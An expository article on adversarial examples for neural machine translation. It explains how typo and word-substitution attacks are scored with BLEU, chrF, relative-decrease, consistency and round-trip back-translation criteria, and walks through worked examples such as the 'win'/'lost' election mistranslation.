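# Round-trip translation as a test of adversarial examples for machine translation

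## What is an adversarial example for a translation system, and why is it hard to score?

An adversarial example for a machine translation system is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the system translates it badly. Researchers build these inputs to find out where a system fails, and sometimes to train a better one. One way to check whether an alteration did any damage is round-trip translation, which means translating a sentence into the other language and then back again. In *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed comparing the altered sentence with its round-trip translation. Before that paper, researchers usually compared the system's translation of the altered sentence with a human translation of the original sentence.

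Bad translations can do harm even without an attacker. In 2017, police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's system translated his Arabic "Good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. Gupta, He and colleagues cite the case in *Machine Translation Testing via Pathological Invariance* as a reason to test translation systems more thoroughly. An attacker deliberately looks for such failures.

### How the attacks work

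The crudest method is to add typing errors. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) swapped two neighbouring letters (*noise* becomes *nosie*), replaced a letter with one from a neighbouring key (*noide*) or scrambled the whole word (*iones*). They also collected real mistakes from Wikipedia edit histories and learners' essays. For one French-to-English system, one swap in every word of four letters or more cut the BLEU score, a 0-to-100 measure explained below, from 42.54 to 10.52. Real mistakes cut it to 17.42. Belinkov and Bisk also gave a German passage with scrambled letters to a native speaker who did not know the internet joke behind it. The speaker translated it properly, but two state-of-the-art systems and a third that Belinkov and Bisk had trained themselves produced nonsense.

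If a person can still read the sentence, it is fair to expect the system to translate what the writer meant.

Random typos are closer to noise than to an attack. In *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) instead chose edits that would damage the translation. They used "white-box" attacks, in which the attacker has access to the model's internals. They used the model's gradient to estimate which character changes would hurt the translation most, then searched for a damaging combination. These attacks could be significantly stronger than "black-box" attacks, in which the attacker has no such access. Some of their attacks had a narrower aim, such as removing a particular word from the translation or forcing one in.

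Other attackers replace whole words. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the French question *Pourquoi faire cela ?* ("Why do this?"). An attack free to pick any word replaced *Pourquoi* with *construisant* ("building"). An attack limited to the ten nearest words in the model's embedding space, where related words tend to lie close together, picked *interrogez* ("interrogate"). A third attack, which could only swap letters, produced *Puorquoi*, the only one of the three changes that leaves the original question recognisable.

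Zhang and colleagues still prefer word substitution because a spell checker repairs most typos and a correctly spelled sentence is a more realistic input. They also point out that antonyms, like synonyms, can be neighbours in embedding space. An attack that substitutes a nearby word may well introduce one with the opposite meaning.

### Notation

| Symbol | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| f | the victim model, the source-to-target system under attack |
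| g | the backward model, a target-to-source system |
| x, x′ | the original sentence and the perturbed sentence |
| y = f(x), y′ = f(x′) | the victim's translations of the two |
| x̂ = g(f(x)), x̂′ = g(f(x′)) | the reconstructions, i.e. what comes back from the round trip |

The original reference is a human translation of x, made before the attack. A single-direction measure scores only the forward translation, usually by comparing y′ with that reference. A reconstruction score compares a sentence with its reconstruction, either x with x̂ or x′ with x̂′. Notation varies between papers, and Michel and colleagues write x̂ for the perturbed sentence, while Zhang and colleagues write x′.

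### Why images are easier

Adversarial examples first became well known in image classification, where scoring them is simple. The classifier picks one label from a fixed list, and the attacker adds noise too faint for a person to see. A picture of a cat still shows a cat with the noise added, so the correct label is unchanged. If the classifier labeled the original picture correctly and gives the altered one a different label, it has made a mistake.

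Neither part of this carries over to translation. Michel and colleagues note that readers can generally see even a single changed letter, and text has no agreed measure of distance comparable to pixel differences in images. More importantly, changing a word may change the correct translation. *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2019) reproduces an example from earlier work in which an attack changed two men "playing on the street corner" to "playing frisbee in the park". The German translation changed a great deal, as it should have given the new meaning.

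Scoring is also hard because a sentence has many correct translations. A correct output may not match the reference exactly, so evaluators measure how similar the two are.

### BLEU and chrF

BLEU comes from Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*. The idea, as the same group put it in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (2002), is that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. To calculate it, take every run of one, two, three and four words in the candidate translation and find what fraction of each also occurs in the reference. (A repeated word earns credit only as often as the reference contains it.) Call the fractions p₁ to p₄. Then

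BLEU = BP × (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^¼

where BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 if the candidate is at least as long as the reference. For a shorter candidate it is e^(1 − r/c), with r the length of the reference and c the length of the candidate. People usually multiply the result by 100.

BLEU can score a wrong translation higher than a correct one. Suppose the reference is "the committee will meet again on Monday morning" and a candidate has "Friday" instead of "Monday". The candidate matches 7 of 8 single words, 5 of 7 pairs, 4 of 6 triples and 3 of 5 runs of four. The product of these fractions is 0.25, its fourth root is 0.71, and BLEU is 71. The candidate "the committee meets again on Monday morning" is correct, but its fractions are 6/7, 4/6, 2/5 and 1/4, and BLEU penalizes it for being one word short, so it scores 42.

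chrF does the same kind of matching on runs of characters, normally from one to six of them. It averages precision P (the share of the candidate's runs that the reference contains) and recall R (the share of the reference's runs that the candidate contains) over the six lengths and combines them. The common version gives recall more weight:

chrF = 5PR / (4P + R)

If the reference is the single word "elections" and the candidate is "election", every run of letters in the candidate matches, so P = 1. Recall falls from 8/9 for single letters to 3/4 for runs of six and averages 0.83. chrF is then 0.86, or 86 out of 100, where BLEU would find no matching word. This tolerance helps with typos and heavily inflected languages. It helps less with meaning, since the translation in which the committee meets on the wrong day gets a chrF of 85 and the correct paraphrase gets 77.

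Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to pool its counts over a whole test set, but attack papers often apply it to one sentence at a time, where it is much less reliable. If a short translation shares no four-word sequence with the reference, its four-word precision, p₄, is zero, which makes the whole score zero unless the software applies smoothing.

### Two separate questions

Two questions about an attack are easy to confuse. Meaning preservation is whether the attacker's edited sentence x′ still means what x meant, and judging it involves no translation system. Translation fidelity is whether the victim system's output y′ means what x′ means, which can be judged without knowing x.

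Either can hold without the other, and all four combinations occur:

| | y′ is faithful to x′ | y′ is not faithful to x′ |
|---|---|---|
| **x′ means the same as x** | A doubled letter, which the victim translates as if the word were spelled correctly. | A Chinese headline about a suicide bombing in Jerusalem loses one character. The output is "eastern jerusalem explores a case of eastern europe" (Zou and colleagues). |
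| **x′ means something else** | The street corner becomes frisbee in the park, and the German follows. | "Win" becomes "lost", and the Chinese does not change (Zhang and colleagues). |

The top right cell is what most people mean by an adversarial example. Michel and colleagues define the term this way, as an edit that keeps the meaning of the source but destroys the meaning of the translation.

In the top row, the original reference is suitable for scoring because x′ means what x meant, so a good translation of x is also a good translation of x′, give or take the wording. In the bottom row the original reference is unsuitable, and using it can cause two kinds of error. A good translation of the frisbee sentence would score very low against a reference about a street corner, and an evaluator would count it as a successful attack, which is a false alarm. The other error is a miss, where the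 victim mistranslates a sentence but the evaluator does not count it as adversarial.

Real outputs often mix the two kinds of change, so *TransFool* (2023), a paper on a word-substitution attack, colour-codes its examples. Brown marks the parts of the translation that changed because the attacker changed the corresponding words, and orange marks the other changes. Only the orange changes are evidence against the model, but a similarity score counts both.

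### "Win" and "lost"

In October 2020 a user of Google's translation forum reported the case in the bottom right cell. Zhang and colleagues reproduce it with its grammatical error and wrong first name. The original sentence x was "John Biden just win the election". Google Translate returned 约翰·拜登刚刚赢得了大选, which means that he has just won the general election. The perturbed sentence x′ was "John Biden just lost the election", and its translation y′ was identical.

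Any measure that compares y′ with the original reference gives it the same score as y. Because the score doesn't drop, the attack appears to have failed and the system appears stable. But a Chinese reader who relies on y′ will believe the opposite of what the English means.

Comparing x with x′ does not settle the question either. The changed word is the fourth of six, so every run of four words contains it, and the unsmoothed BLEU between the two English sentences is zero. Replacing "win" with "clinch" also gives zero, though it barely changes the meaning, so a zero score does not show that the meaning has been reversed.

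By Michel and colleagues' definition, this is not an adversarial example, because the edit changed the meaning. That seems right as a verdict on the attacker, who cannot claim to have fooled the system with a harmless change. But the system still made a serious error, because it received a short, correctly spelled, unambiguous sentence and gave it the opposite meaning. A fair score therefore has to report both that the edit did not preserve meaning and that the translation was not faithful, and it should count the second failure against the system regardless of the first. No single number for the change between y and y′ can do this, because the two are identical.

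Gupta and colleagues built a testing method on the same observation, that two sentences with different meanings should not share a translation. The method changes or deletes part of an English sentence and reports the pair if the translations are identical. From 200 sentences, translated into Hindi and Chinese, it found 308 wrong translations in Google Translate and 223 in Microsoft's Bing translator. In one pair, the American South "has emerged" as a hub of car manufacturing in one sentence and "has died" as one in the other, but both have the same Chinese translation. The method needs no reference translation, but it works only if the edit changes the meaning, which automatic edits do not guarantee. At the loosest setting, its average precision was only 56.6%. A stricter filter left 28 reports, all of them correct.

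A translation system can also reverse the meaning of a sentence that nobody has edited. Hong Kong Free Press (2019) reported that in June 2019 the news agency AFP typed "I am sad to see Hong Kong become part of China" into Google Translate and got a Chinese translation with "happy" in place of "sad". In a Google support thread started by Jimmy Lin 6360 (2019), a reply recommended by a Google employee attributed such translations to "unintentional mistakes like translating a negative to a positive".

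### What depends on the score

People use scores of this kind to decide which systems are robust. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) added typos to a growing share of the words in a test set and measured the drop in scores from COMET, a trained model that rates a translation given the source and a reference. For English to German with two letters swapped in every word, the paper's fitted line predicts a loss of 73.6 points for a small single-pair model and 3.9 points for GPT-3.5. On clean text, the two models were less than four points apart. This is good evidence that the larger models of that time handled typos far better than the systems Belinkov and Bisk had tested.

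Peters and Martins gave COMET the clean source, not the misspelled one, so the scores are valid only if the typos didn't change the meaning. That assumption is mostly reasonable for swapped letters, but it would be a serious mistake for word substitutions, because a system that still translated "win" after it had been changed to "lost" would be scored as perfectly robust.

Which attacks look strong also depends on the score. Zou and colleagues divided the relative loss of BLEU by the amount of change to the source. On one Chinese-to-English model, plain random noise scored highest, at 2.58 against 0.95 for their own method. They then asked people to rate how much of the source's meaning had survived, on a scale from 0 to 5. The noise got 1.39 and their method 3.73, and they excluded the noise from the comparison as not a legitimate attack.

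Developers also train systems on adversarial sentences, normally pairing x′ with the original reference. This works for typos. Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) found in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* that training on artificial typos made a system better at handling real ones without making it worse on clean text. But if the edit changed the meaning, the reference is a wrong translation of x′, and the system learns from it. When Michel and colleagues trained a Czech-to-English model only on sentences with unrestricted word substitutions, its chrF on ordinary text fell from 44.2 to 41.4, while training on letter swaps left it at 43.7. They thought the mismatched pairs were probably the cause. Giving the clean sentences equal weight in training raised the score to 43.7.

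## How do single-direction measures score an attack, and where do they go wrong?

Michel and colleagues turned their definition of an adversarial example into a score with two parts. One part measures how close the perturbed sentence x′ is to the original x. The other measures how much worse the translation matches the original reference after the perturbation.

Write sim(a, b) for the similarity of two sentences on a scale from 0 to 1, and ref for the original reference. Source similarity is sim(x, x′). The damage to the translation is the relative decrease, d:

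d = [sim(y, ref) − sim(y′, ref)] / sim(y, ref)

If y′ scores as well as y or better, d is zero. The success of the attack is the sum

S = sim(x, x′) + d

and the attack succeeds if S is greater than 1.

The threshold can be rewritten as d > 1 − sim(x, x′), which means the translation lost more similarity than the source did. Suppose an attacker changes "Monday" to "Friday" and the victim model translates the new sentence correctly. The source now differs from the original by one word, and the translation is one word further from the reference, so the two changes should roughly cancel out and leave S near 1. The framework therefore partly accounts for edits that change the meaning, which a plain drop in BLEU does not.

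Dividing by sim(y, ref) makes languages easier to compare. The same type of system scored a chrF of 57 on unaltered French and 46 on unaltered Czech, so a ten-point loss is 17% of the French score and 22% of the Czech score. Michel and colleagues recommend reporting source similarity and relative decrease separately, and using S only when a single number is needed.

### Two attacks on French sentences

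The paper works through one success and one failure, both with chrF as the similarity score. In the first, the French sentence means roughly that some people reinvest money directly by starting more lawsuits. The attack misspelled three words, as *Ilss*, *dierctement* and *engagaent*. The victim had translated the original, already poorly, as "They direct it directly by engaging more cases". It translated the misspelled version as just "de plus." Source similarity is 0.81 and the relative decrease is 0.84, so S is 1.65. This score is right because a French speaker can still read the misspelled sentence and the output is useless.

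In the second, *C'était en Juillet 1969* ("It was in July 1969") became *C'étiat en Jiullet 1969*. Source similarity is only 0.54, because two misspelled words are a large part of such a short sentence. The relative decrease is 0, so S is 0.54 and the attack counts as a failure.

This verdict is harder to accept because the translation lost the month. The victim model translated the original as "This was in July 1969." and the misspelled version as "This is. in 1969." A French reader would still recognise the month in the misspelled source, so by the paper's own definition this looks like a successful attack, if a small one. The score does not reflect this because the reference, "This is from July, 1969.", shares "This is" with the broken translation, while the good translation has "This was". Calculating chrF gives 35 for the broken translation and 34 for the good one, so the score does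 not decrease.

The reference still fits x′ here, since the typos did not change the meaning. The miss comes entirely from matching characters instead of meaning.

### Which attacks pass

Michel and colleagues compared the three attacks described earlier: one free to substitute any word, one limited to the ten nearest words in embedding space, and one that could only swap letters. Each changed up to three words per sentence. These are the French-to-English results, on a scale of 0 to 100, for an LSTM (an older type of neural network) that worked with a fixed vocabulary of 40,000 whole words:

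| Attack | Source chrF | Relative decrease in chrF | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 74.29 | 25.59 | 99.88 |
| Ten nearest words | 77.62 | 15.22 | 92.84 |
| Letter swaps | 86.62 | 23.60 | 110.22 |

Only letter swaps pass, and they also pass on every other system and language pair in the paper. The experiment's design made passing somewhat easier, because the attack chose misspellings outside the victim's vocabulary, and a word-based system has no entry for such words. Letter swaps still pass on an LSTM that splits unfamiliar words into smaller pieces, with a relative decrease of 19.75.

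The unrestricted attack did the most damage to the translation, but also to the source. Its sum is 0.12 points short of the threshold. On the system with smaller word pieces, the sum is 100.53, so the same attack passes. Which side of the threshold it falls on means little. A sum near 100 is roughly what we would expect if the victim system correctly translated sentences whose meaning had changed, but a mixture of harmless edits and serious failures could produce the same average.

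The comparison between systems has a similar ambiguity. Nearest-word substitutions caused a relative decrease of 15.22 on the word-based LSTM and 18.59 on a word-based transformer, at almost the same source chrF. Michel and colleagues take this as a sign that transformers are less robust to such substitutions, and they may be right. But a system that translated the substituted words more faithfully would also show a larger relative decrease, because its output would move further from the original reference.

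They also concede that chrF may favour letter swaps over nearest-word substitutions, because a swap leaves most characters in place. When they measured source similarity with METEOR, which matches words and gives credit for shared stems and synonyms, the nearest-word attack did better in Czech and German, but not in French. They defend chrF because it agrees better with human judgments than METEOR does, even on nearest-word substitutions alone. This only partly answers the objection, since a score can rank edits of one kind well and still rate another kind too generously.

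### How well chrF agrees with people

To choose a similarity score, Michel and colleagues ran a human study on the French-to-English LSTM. Raters compared 900 original French sentences with their perturbed versions, 300 from each attack, with equal numbers of sentences having one, two or three words changed. They also compared the English reference with the victim model's output in 1,200 pairs, 900 from perturbed inputs and 300 from unaltered ones.

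Raters scored each pair of sentences from 0 to 5. A 0 meant the meanings were completely different or one sentence was meaningless, and a 2 meant some key information differed. Both 4 and 5 meant the meaning was essentially equal, but a 5 also required both sentences to be well formed. Two people rated each pair independently, and a third made the final decision if they disagreed.

The table gives the correlation between each automatic score and the human ratings, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

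| Sentence pairs | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, all attacks | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| French, any word | 0.274 | 0.572 | 0.599 |
| French, ten nearest words | 0.534 | 0.584 | 0.606 |
| French, letter swaps | 0.274 | 0.319 | 0.383 |
| English, all outputs | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |

chrF is the best of the three in every row, although its lead over METEOR in English is not statistically significant. This is a good reason to prefer it to BLEU. It is a much weaker reason to trust it on a single sentence, since a correlation of 0.586 means that chrF accounts for only about a third of the variation in the ratings (0.586² = 0.34).

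The share is about 15% for letter swaps, the only attack that consistently passes. A possible harmless explanation is that readers understand nearly all the swaps, so the ratings hardly vary and there is little for any score to predict. The raters also had no specific instructions about typos, so some may have marked misspelled sentences down more than others did.

Michel and colleagues found that 90% of the French pairs that people rated as having the same meaning (a 4 or 5) had a chrF above 78. To use 78 as a threshold for same meaning, we would need to know what share of the pairs above 78 have the same meaning, which this figure does not measure.

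The share of same-meaning pairs with a chrF above 78 can be very different from the share of pairs above 78 that have the same meaning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people rated 400 of the 900 pairs 4 or 5, and 360 of those 400, or 90%, have a chrF above 78. If 240 of the other 500 pairs are also above 78, only 360 of the 600 high-scoring pairs, or 60%, have the same meaning. The earlier sentence about the committee, for example, got a chrF of 85 despite having the wrong day. An attacker who changes one short word in a long sentence will usually stay above 78, whatever the word was.

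This matters more once attackers optimise the score. Michel (2021) notes in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, a doctoral thesis that includes the same framework, that Zou and colleagues later used such measures as rewards when training an attack. A search rewarded for high source similarity and a large relative decrease can score well by finding sentences where those numbers are misleading.

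In the human study, too, nobody compared y′ with x′. Raters compared x with x′ and the reference with the output. Replacing chrF with perfect human judgement would fix the July example, because a person would notice the missing month, but that person would still judge the translation against a reference written for x.

### When the reference no longer fits

Zhang and colleagues' main objection was that the perturbed sentence has no reference translation. It would be hard to prepare one in advance, since the attack determines what the sentence will be.

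In the example, a Chinese sentence reports the chair of a conference as saying that "high and new technologies" have promoted the development of countries in Asia, Europe and America. The attack replaced the verb for the chair's statement with a plain "said", 高新技术 (high and new technology) with 高层 (the top leadership), and "development" with "growth". The victim model's new output was that "the high-level leadership has promoted the growth of asian and european countries".

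That is an acceptable translation of the new sentence. It leaves out America, but so did the victim model's translation of the original. Yet the BLEU score against the original reference falls from 39.20 to 2.86.

The score fell so far partly because BLEU rewards sequences of words that match the reference. The first translation got most of its score from a run of ten words it shared with the reference, from "that high and new technologies" to "the development of". Two of the three substitutions were inside that run. Afterwards, the output and the old reference shared no sequence of three words.

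Zhang and colleagues also give a reference for the new sentence, and the output shares nine consecutive words with it. Applying the BLEU formula directly gives about 34 for this pair and 36 for the original pair. The latter score is slightly below the paper's figure, presumably because the software splits words differently. With a suitable reference, the drop shrinks from 36 points to about two.

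The allowance for source changes in Michel and colleagues' framework does not prevent this false alarm. BLEU between the two Chinese sentences is 61.34, so source similarity is 0.61. The relative decrease is (39.20 − 2.86) / 39.20, or 0.93. S is therefore 1.54, nearly as high as for the attack that reduced a whole French sentence to "de plus." The loss in source similarity was supposed to cancel out the loss in translation score, but that works only if the same change in meaning removes about as many matches in Chinese as in English.

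Zhang and colleagues count the second perturbed sentence in the same table as a real success. It has the leadership promoting "development" again, but it calls the meeting a 代表大会, a congress or convention. The victim model translated its chair as "the chairman of the npc standing committee", a particular office in China's national legislature. This is a mistranslation, yet by the BLEU formula it scores about 12 against the original reference, because "promoted the development of" matches again. The faithful output scores only 2.86, so BLEU against the original reference ranks the two outputs the wrong way round.

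In *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) counted how often this happens with a narrower type of attack, which aims to make one particular word appear in the translation or disappear from it. Evaluators judge such attacks against the original reference. If the reference contains the Chinese word for "working" and the new output doesn't, the attack counts as a success. This assumes that x′ still has the meaning of x, which Wu and colleagues call the label-preserving assumption. The assumption clearly fails if the attacker deletes "working" from the English.

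They ran several attacks on 1,418 English sentences from a news translation test and used a bilingual dictionary to check whether the attack had added or removed the source word itself. If it had, they marked the example as invalid.

| Attack | Aim | Success rate | Invalid examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Sick | make a word appear | 59.17% | 44.22% |
| Targeted Flips | make a word disappear | 45.59% | 67.71% |
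| Random replacement of 30% of the input | make a word disappear | 53.89% | 64.05% |

Without the invalid examples, the success rate is about 33% for Seq2Sick and 15% for Targeted Flips. Random replacement, which has no strategy, appeared to beat Targeted Flips. When Wu and colleagues prohibited changes to the targeted word and required every dictionary translation of it to disappear, random replacement succeeded 10.60% of the time on the same system, against 34.47% for Targeted Flips. The order of the two attacks reversed, but the before-and-after figures are only roughly comparable because the test sentences and the criterion were not identical.

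This is strong evidence that false alarms are common in targeted attacks that can edit any word. It does not establish the false-alarm rate for attacks scored with BLEU or chrF, where an edit to one word removes only part of the score. A dictionary check can also miss unlisted synonyms.

*Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) still assumes that the reference translations fit the changed text. It describes translation as classification with infinitely many labels, in which each reference translation is a label. In tests on Baidu, Ali and Google's translators, it reports relative decreases of up to 0.64 in BLEU and 0.62 in chrF, and semantic similarity of up to 0.881. High similarity makes it more likely that the references still fit, but some of the decrease may come from correct translation of the changed words.

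### When the output does not change

An outdated reference can also hide an error. In the "win" and "lost" example, the translation is identical, so the relative decrease is exactly zero. S then equals the source similarity, which can't exceed 1, so under this framework no attack can succeed if the translation doesn't change, however badly it fits the new sentence.

A better measure of source similarity would not help, because a person who noticed that "lost" reverses the meaning would give the two English sentences a low similarity rating, and S would fall further.

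*Sometimes We Want Translationese* (Parthasarathi, Sinha and colleagues, 2021) systematically measures how far translation systems ignore changes to the source's word order. It compares the output for each reordered sentence with two references. Robustness is the output's similarity to the original reference, and faithfulness is its similarity to that reference after the same reordering. If someone changes "the dog bit the man" to "the man bit the dog", a system that still translates the original sentence gets full marks for robustness.

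They reordered English sentences in 16 ways and translated them into seven languages with publicly available transformer models. Robustness was higher than faithfulness for every language and every kind of reordering. The models tended to restore the usual order.

That makes misses a realistic concern, but we can't tell from these results how many there were. Many of the reorderings, such as writing the whole sentence backwards, produced nonsense with no correct translation, and restoring a sensible order may be the most useful thing a system can do with it. The reordered reference is also a crude standard, since languages such as German and Japanese use word order differently from English. Swapping two nouns is a better test, because the result is usually grammatical and often has a different meaning.

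### Two measures from Niu and colleagues

Niu, Mathur and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation*, started from a different complaint. Researchers often reported only the BLEU score on noisy text, which mixes up how good a system is with how much the noise affects it. In their hypothetical example, one system falls from 40 to 38 and another stays at 37. The first is still the better choice for noisy text, but it is more sensitive to noise. Their first measure captures this as a ratio:

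ROBUST = sim(y′, ref) / sim(y, ref)

The first system scores 0.95 and the second 1. Apart from the rule that d cannot be negative, ROBUST equals 1 − d, where d is the target half of Michel and colleagues' framework. ROBUST depends on the original reference in the same way as d.

Their second measure, CONSIS, compares the two outputs, y and y′, with each other instead of with a reference translation. BLEU can change depending on which output is treated as the reference, so they calculate it in both directions and take the harmonic mean.

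They tested both measures on eight translation directions with two kinds of noise. One misspelled each word with a probability of 10%, and the other changed the capitalisation of half the sentences. In their opening example, one wrong letter in a Finnish sentence changed the translation from "It certainly seems very likely" to "It will probably darken quite probably."

The measures showed a difference that BLEU on clean text did not. Niu and colleagues compared three ways of splitting words into pieces. For translation into German, all three scored between 39.65 and 39.85 BLEU on clean text. With misspellings, ROBUST ranged from 74% for the standard method to 84% for BPE-Dropout, which randomly varies the splits during training. But on text with naturally occurring errors, neither of the methods that vary the splits was consistently better than the standard one. Niu and colleagues suggest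 that the training data may already have contained common misspellings.

ROBUST and CONSIS agreed closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.98 within each language pair. Niu and colleagues concluded that CONSIS can replace ROBUST when there is no reference, at least for systems of this kind. That is reasonable for typos. Still, some of the agreement arises because they varied the amount of noise, and more noise lowers both scores. Both scores are also higher when a system produces the same translation as before, so their agreement cannot show that the translation should have stayed the same.

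They do warn that consistency is "sufficient but not necessary" for robustness, because a system may translate the same meaning in two different ways and be right both times. But it is sufficient only if x′ means the same as x. Word substitutions often break that condition, as the two cases from Zhang and colleagues show when BLEU is the similarity score throughout:

| Case | Is y′ faithful to x′? | S | ROBUST | CONSIS |
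|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology becomes leadership | Yes, about as well as y was to x | 1.54 | 0.07 | about 50 |
| "Win" becomes "lost" | No | 0 | 1 | 100 |

CONSIS is less extreme than ROBUST on the first case because the two outputs share much of their wording. It still gives the faithful translation half the maximum score and the reversed election result the full score. Removing the reference does not solve the problem, because CONSIS instead uses y, a translation of x, as the standard for x′.

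Niu and colleagues mostly avoid these errors by testing only misspellings and capitalisation, which seldom change what a sentence means. Peters and Martins likewise used typing errors for their COMET comparison. A relative score against the original reference is a sensible choice for such noise.

Word substitutions have no such default. *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* (2024) describes two methods for finding translation bugs with opposite expectations. Structure-invariant testing expects similar sentences to have similar translations, so it treats a large change in the output as suspicious. The method of Gupta and colleagues, described earlier, treats an unchanged output as suspicious. Which expectation is right depends on whether the edit changed the meaning, and neither y nor the original reference shows whether it did.

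## How does the round-trip criterion work, and what does it measure?

Zhang and colleagues avoid the need for a reference translation of x′ by translating the victim's output, y′, back into the source language. A backward model produces this back-translation, x̂′, and the evaluator compares it with x′. If both the victim and the backward model translated faithfully, x̂′ should be close to x′, whatever x′ means.

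### The four conditions

The definition they wanted to replace has three conditions: x′ is close to x, the victim translated x well, and y′ scores badly against the original reference. They kept the first two and replaced the third with two conditions about the round trip. In their version, x′ is an adversarial example if all of these hold for some sentence x in the test set:

1. ‖x′ − x‖ < ε. The perturbed sentence is close to the original.
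2. sim(y, ref) ≥ γ. The victim translated the original well, judged by the original reference.
3. sim(x, x̂) ≥ δ. The original comes back from the round trip in good shape.
4. E(x, x′) ≥ α. The perturbed sentence comes back in much worse shape.

E is what they call the adversarial effect:

E(x, x′) = sim(x, x̂) − sim(x′, x̂′)

The Greek letters are thresholds for the evaluator to choose. The similarity score is BLEU, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

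Condition 2 still needs a human reference, but only for the original sentence. Together with condition 3, it removes sentences that the systems could not handle even before they were perturbed. Condition 3 also limits condition 4, because E can't be larger than sim(x, x̂). If the original's round-trip score is 0.6, for example, E can't reach an α of 0.7.

Condition 1 is the vaguest because it relies on a distance between sentences, and Zhang and colleagues do not say how to measure it.

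Even a good translation seldom comes back word for word. A "film" may return as a "movie", for example, which lowers the BLEU score. E therefore subtracts one score from the other to measure how much worse x′ does than x.

Suppose the original sentence in the election example had been the grammatical "John Biden just won the election" and the backward model returned exactly that, so sim(x, x̂) is 1. The victim model gives "John Biden just lost the election" the same Chinese translation, so the backward model returns the "won" sentence again. Without smoothing, BLEU between the "won" and "lost" sentences is 0. E is therefore 1, its largest possible value, whereas the relative decrease for the same error was zero.

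But the actual original was "John Biden just win the election". A competent backward model would probably correct the grammar and return "won" here too. x̂ would then differ from x in the fourth word, just as x̂′ differs from x′. BLEU would give both pairs the same score, with or without smoothing, so E would be 0. This grammar correction could therefore make the criterion miss the reversed election result in the paper's opening example. Zhang and colleagues don't print the reconstructions, so we can't tell whether this happened.

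### From one sentence to a test set

To score an attack on many sentences, Zhang and colleagues average the adversarial effect. Write sᵢ for the reconstruction score of the i-th original, s′ᵢ for that of its perturbed version, and N for the number of sentences. Mean Decrease (MD) is the average of

Dᵢ = sᵢ − s′ᵢ, or 0 if sᵢ = 0

and Mean Percentage Decrease (MPD) is the average of

PDᵢ = (sᵢ − s′ᵢ) / sᵢ, or 0 if sᵢ = 0

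Here is an invented example with three sentences and BLEU on its usual scale of 0 to 100:

| Sentence | Original, s | Perturbed, s′ | D | PD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 66.7% |
| 2 | 30 | 15 | 15 | 50.0% |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Average | | | **18.3** | **38.9%** |

The first two sentences show why both averages are useful. Sentence 1 lost far more points than sentence 2, but it started with a higher score, so their percentage losses are much closer.

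The third sentence falls under the special rule for zeros. The percentage needs this rule to avoid dividing by zero. The plain decrease could be calculated without it, as 0 − 10 = −10, which would make the Mean Decrease 15. The sentence still counts towards N, and leaving it out would raise the averages to 27.5 and 58.3%. A test set with many originals that score zero will therefore make any attack look weaker.

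A less obvious problem is that the rule covers only an exact zero. If an original scores 5 and its perturbed version scores 20, the percentage decrease is −300%, which cancels out three sentences whose scores the attack reduced to zero. PD cannot go above 100% but has no lower limit. This is more likely to hurt an attack that makes changes blindly than one that checks the score before keeping a change.

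Both averages include every attacked sentence, even any that would fail conditions 2 and 3. Zhang and colleagues report the average of E, computed with the rule for zeros. They give no values for the four thresholds and report no success rate, so they never classify sentences as adversarial or not adversarial in their experiments.

### Three possible comparisons

The round-trip translation of x′ can be compared with more than one sentence, and the choice of sentence determines what the score measures.

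Comparing x̂′ with x′ measures translation fidelity. This is the comparison inside E.

Comparing x̂′ with x measures whether the original message survived both the attack and the translation, which is often what people care about with typing errors. Suppose the victim correctly translates the misspelled month *Jiullet* in the French sentence, and the backward model returns the correctly spelled *juillet*. The reconstruction matches x perfectly, but its spelling differs from x′, so BLEU against x′ would penalise the victim for handling the typo correctly. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing only correctly spelled words, which also makes the inputs more realistic.

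The remaining option is to get trustworthy translations of x and x′, for example from a human translator, and compare them. This measures whether x′ preserves the meaning of x, as long as the translations don't come from the victim model. Comparing the victim's own outputs is the CONSIS measure of Niu and colleagues, on which the election example got a perfect score.

Assuming a perfect backward model and a judge who looks at meaning instead of wording, the three comparisons come out as follows for two of the examples:

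| Comparison | "Win" becomes "lost", Chinese unchanged | Technology becomes leadership, translated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| x̂′ with x′ | Different, because the victim mistranslated x′ | Same, because the victim translated x′ faithfully |
| x̂′ with x | Same, because the old message came through | Different, because the old message is gone |
| Trusted translations of x and x′ | Different, because the edit changed the meaning | Different, because the edit changed the meaning |

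For word substitutions, the first row is the right one for finding faults in the victim model. The second row would produce the same miss and the same false alarm as the original reference.

But the first row gives no information about the last. The election example counts as an attack even though it reverses the meaning of the source. Zhang and colleagues seem to intend this, since they present the example as an effective attack that the older definition misses. Their definition drops the older requirement that the meaning stay the same, so it allows antonyms.

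### What limits the change in meaning

In practice, the limits on substitution have to do the work of condition 1. There are three of them:

- The attack may replace a word only with one of its ten nearest neighbours in the embedding space of a masked language model (a model trained to fill in missing words).
- A parser filters the candidates, so that the replacement fits the grammar of the sentence. The filter also excludes positions such as punctuation marks.
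- The attack replaces 20% of the words.

None of these constraints checks the meaning. Antonyms such as "won" and "lost" can also be neighbours, and a parser would accept either. The election sentence has six words, so changing one is within the 20% limit. In a 30-word sentence, the attack changes six words, which is a lot for an input described as "slightly altered".

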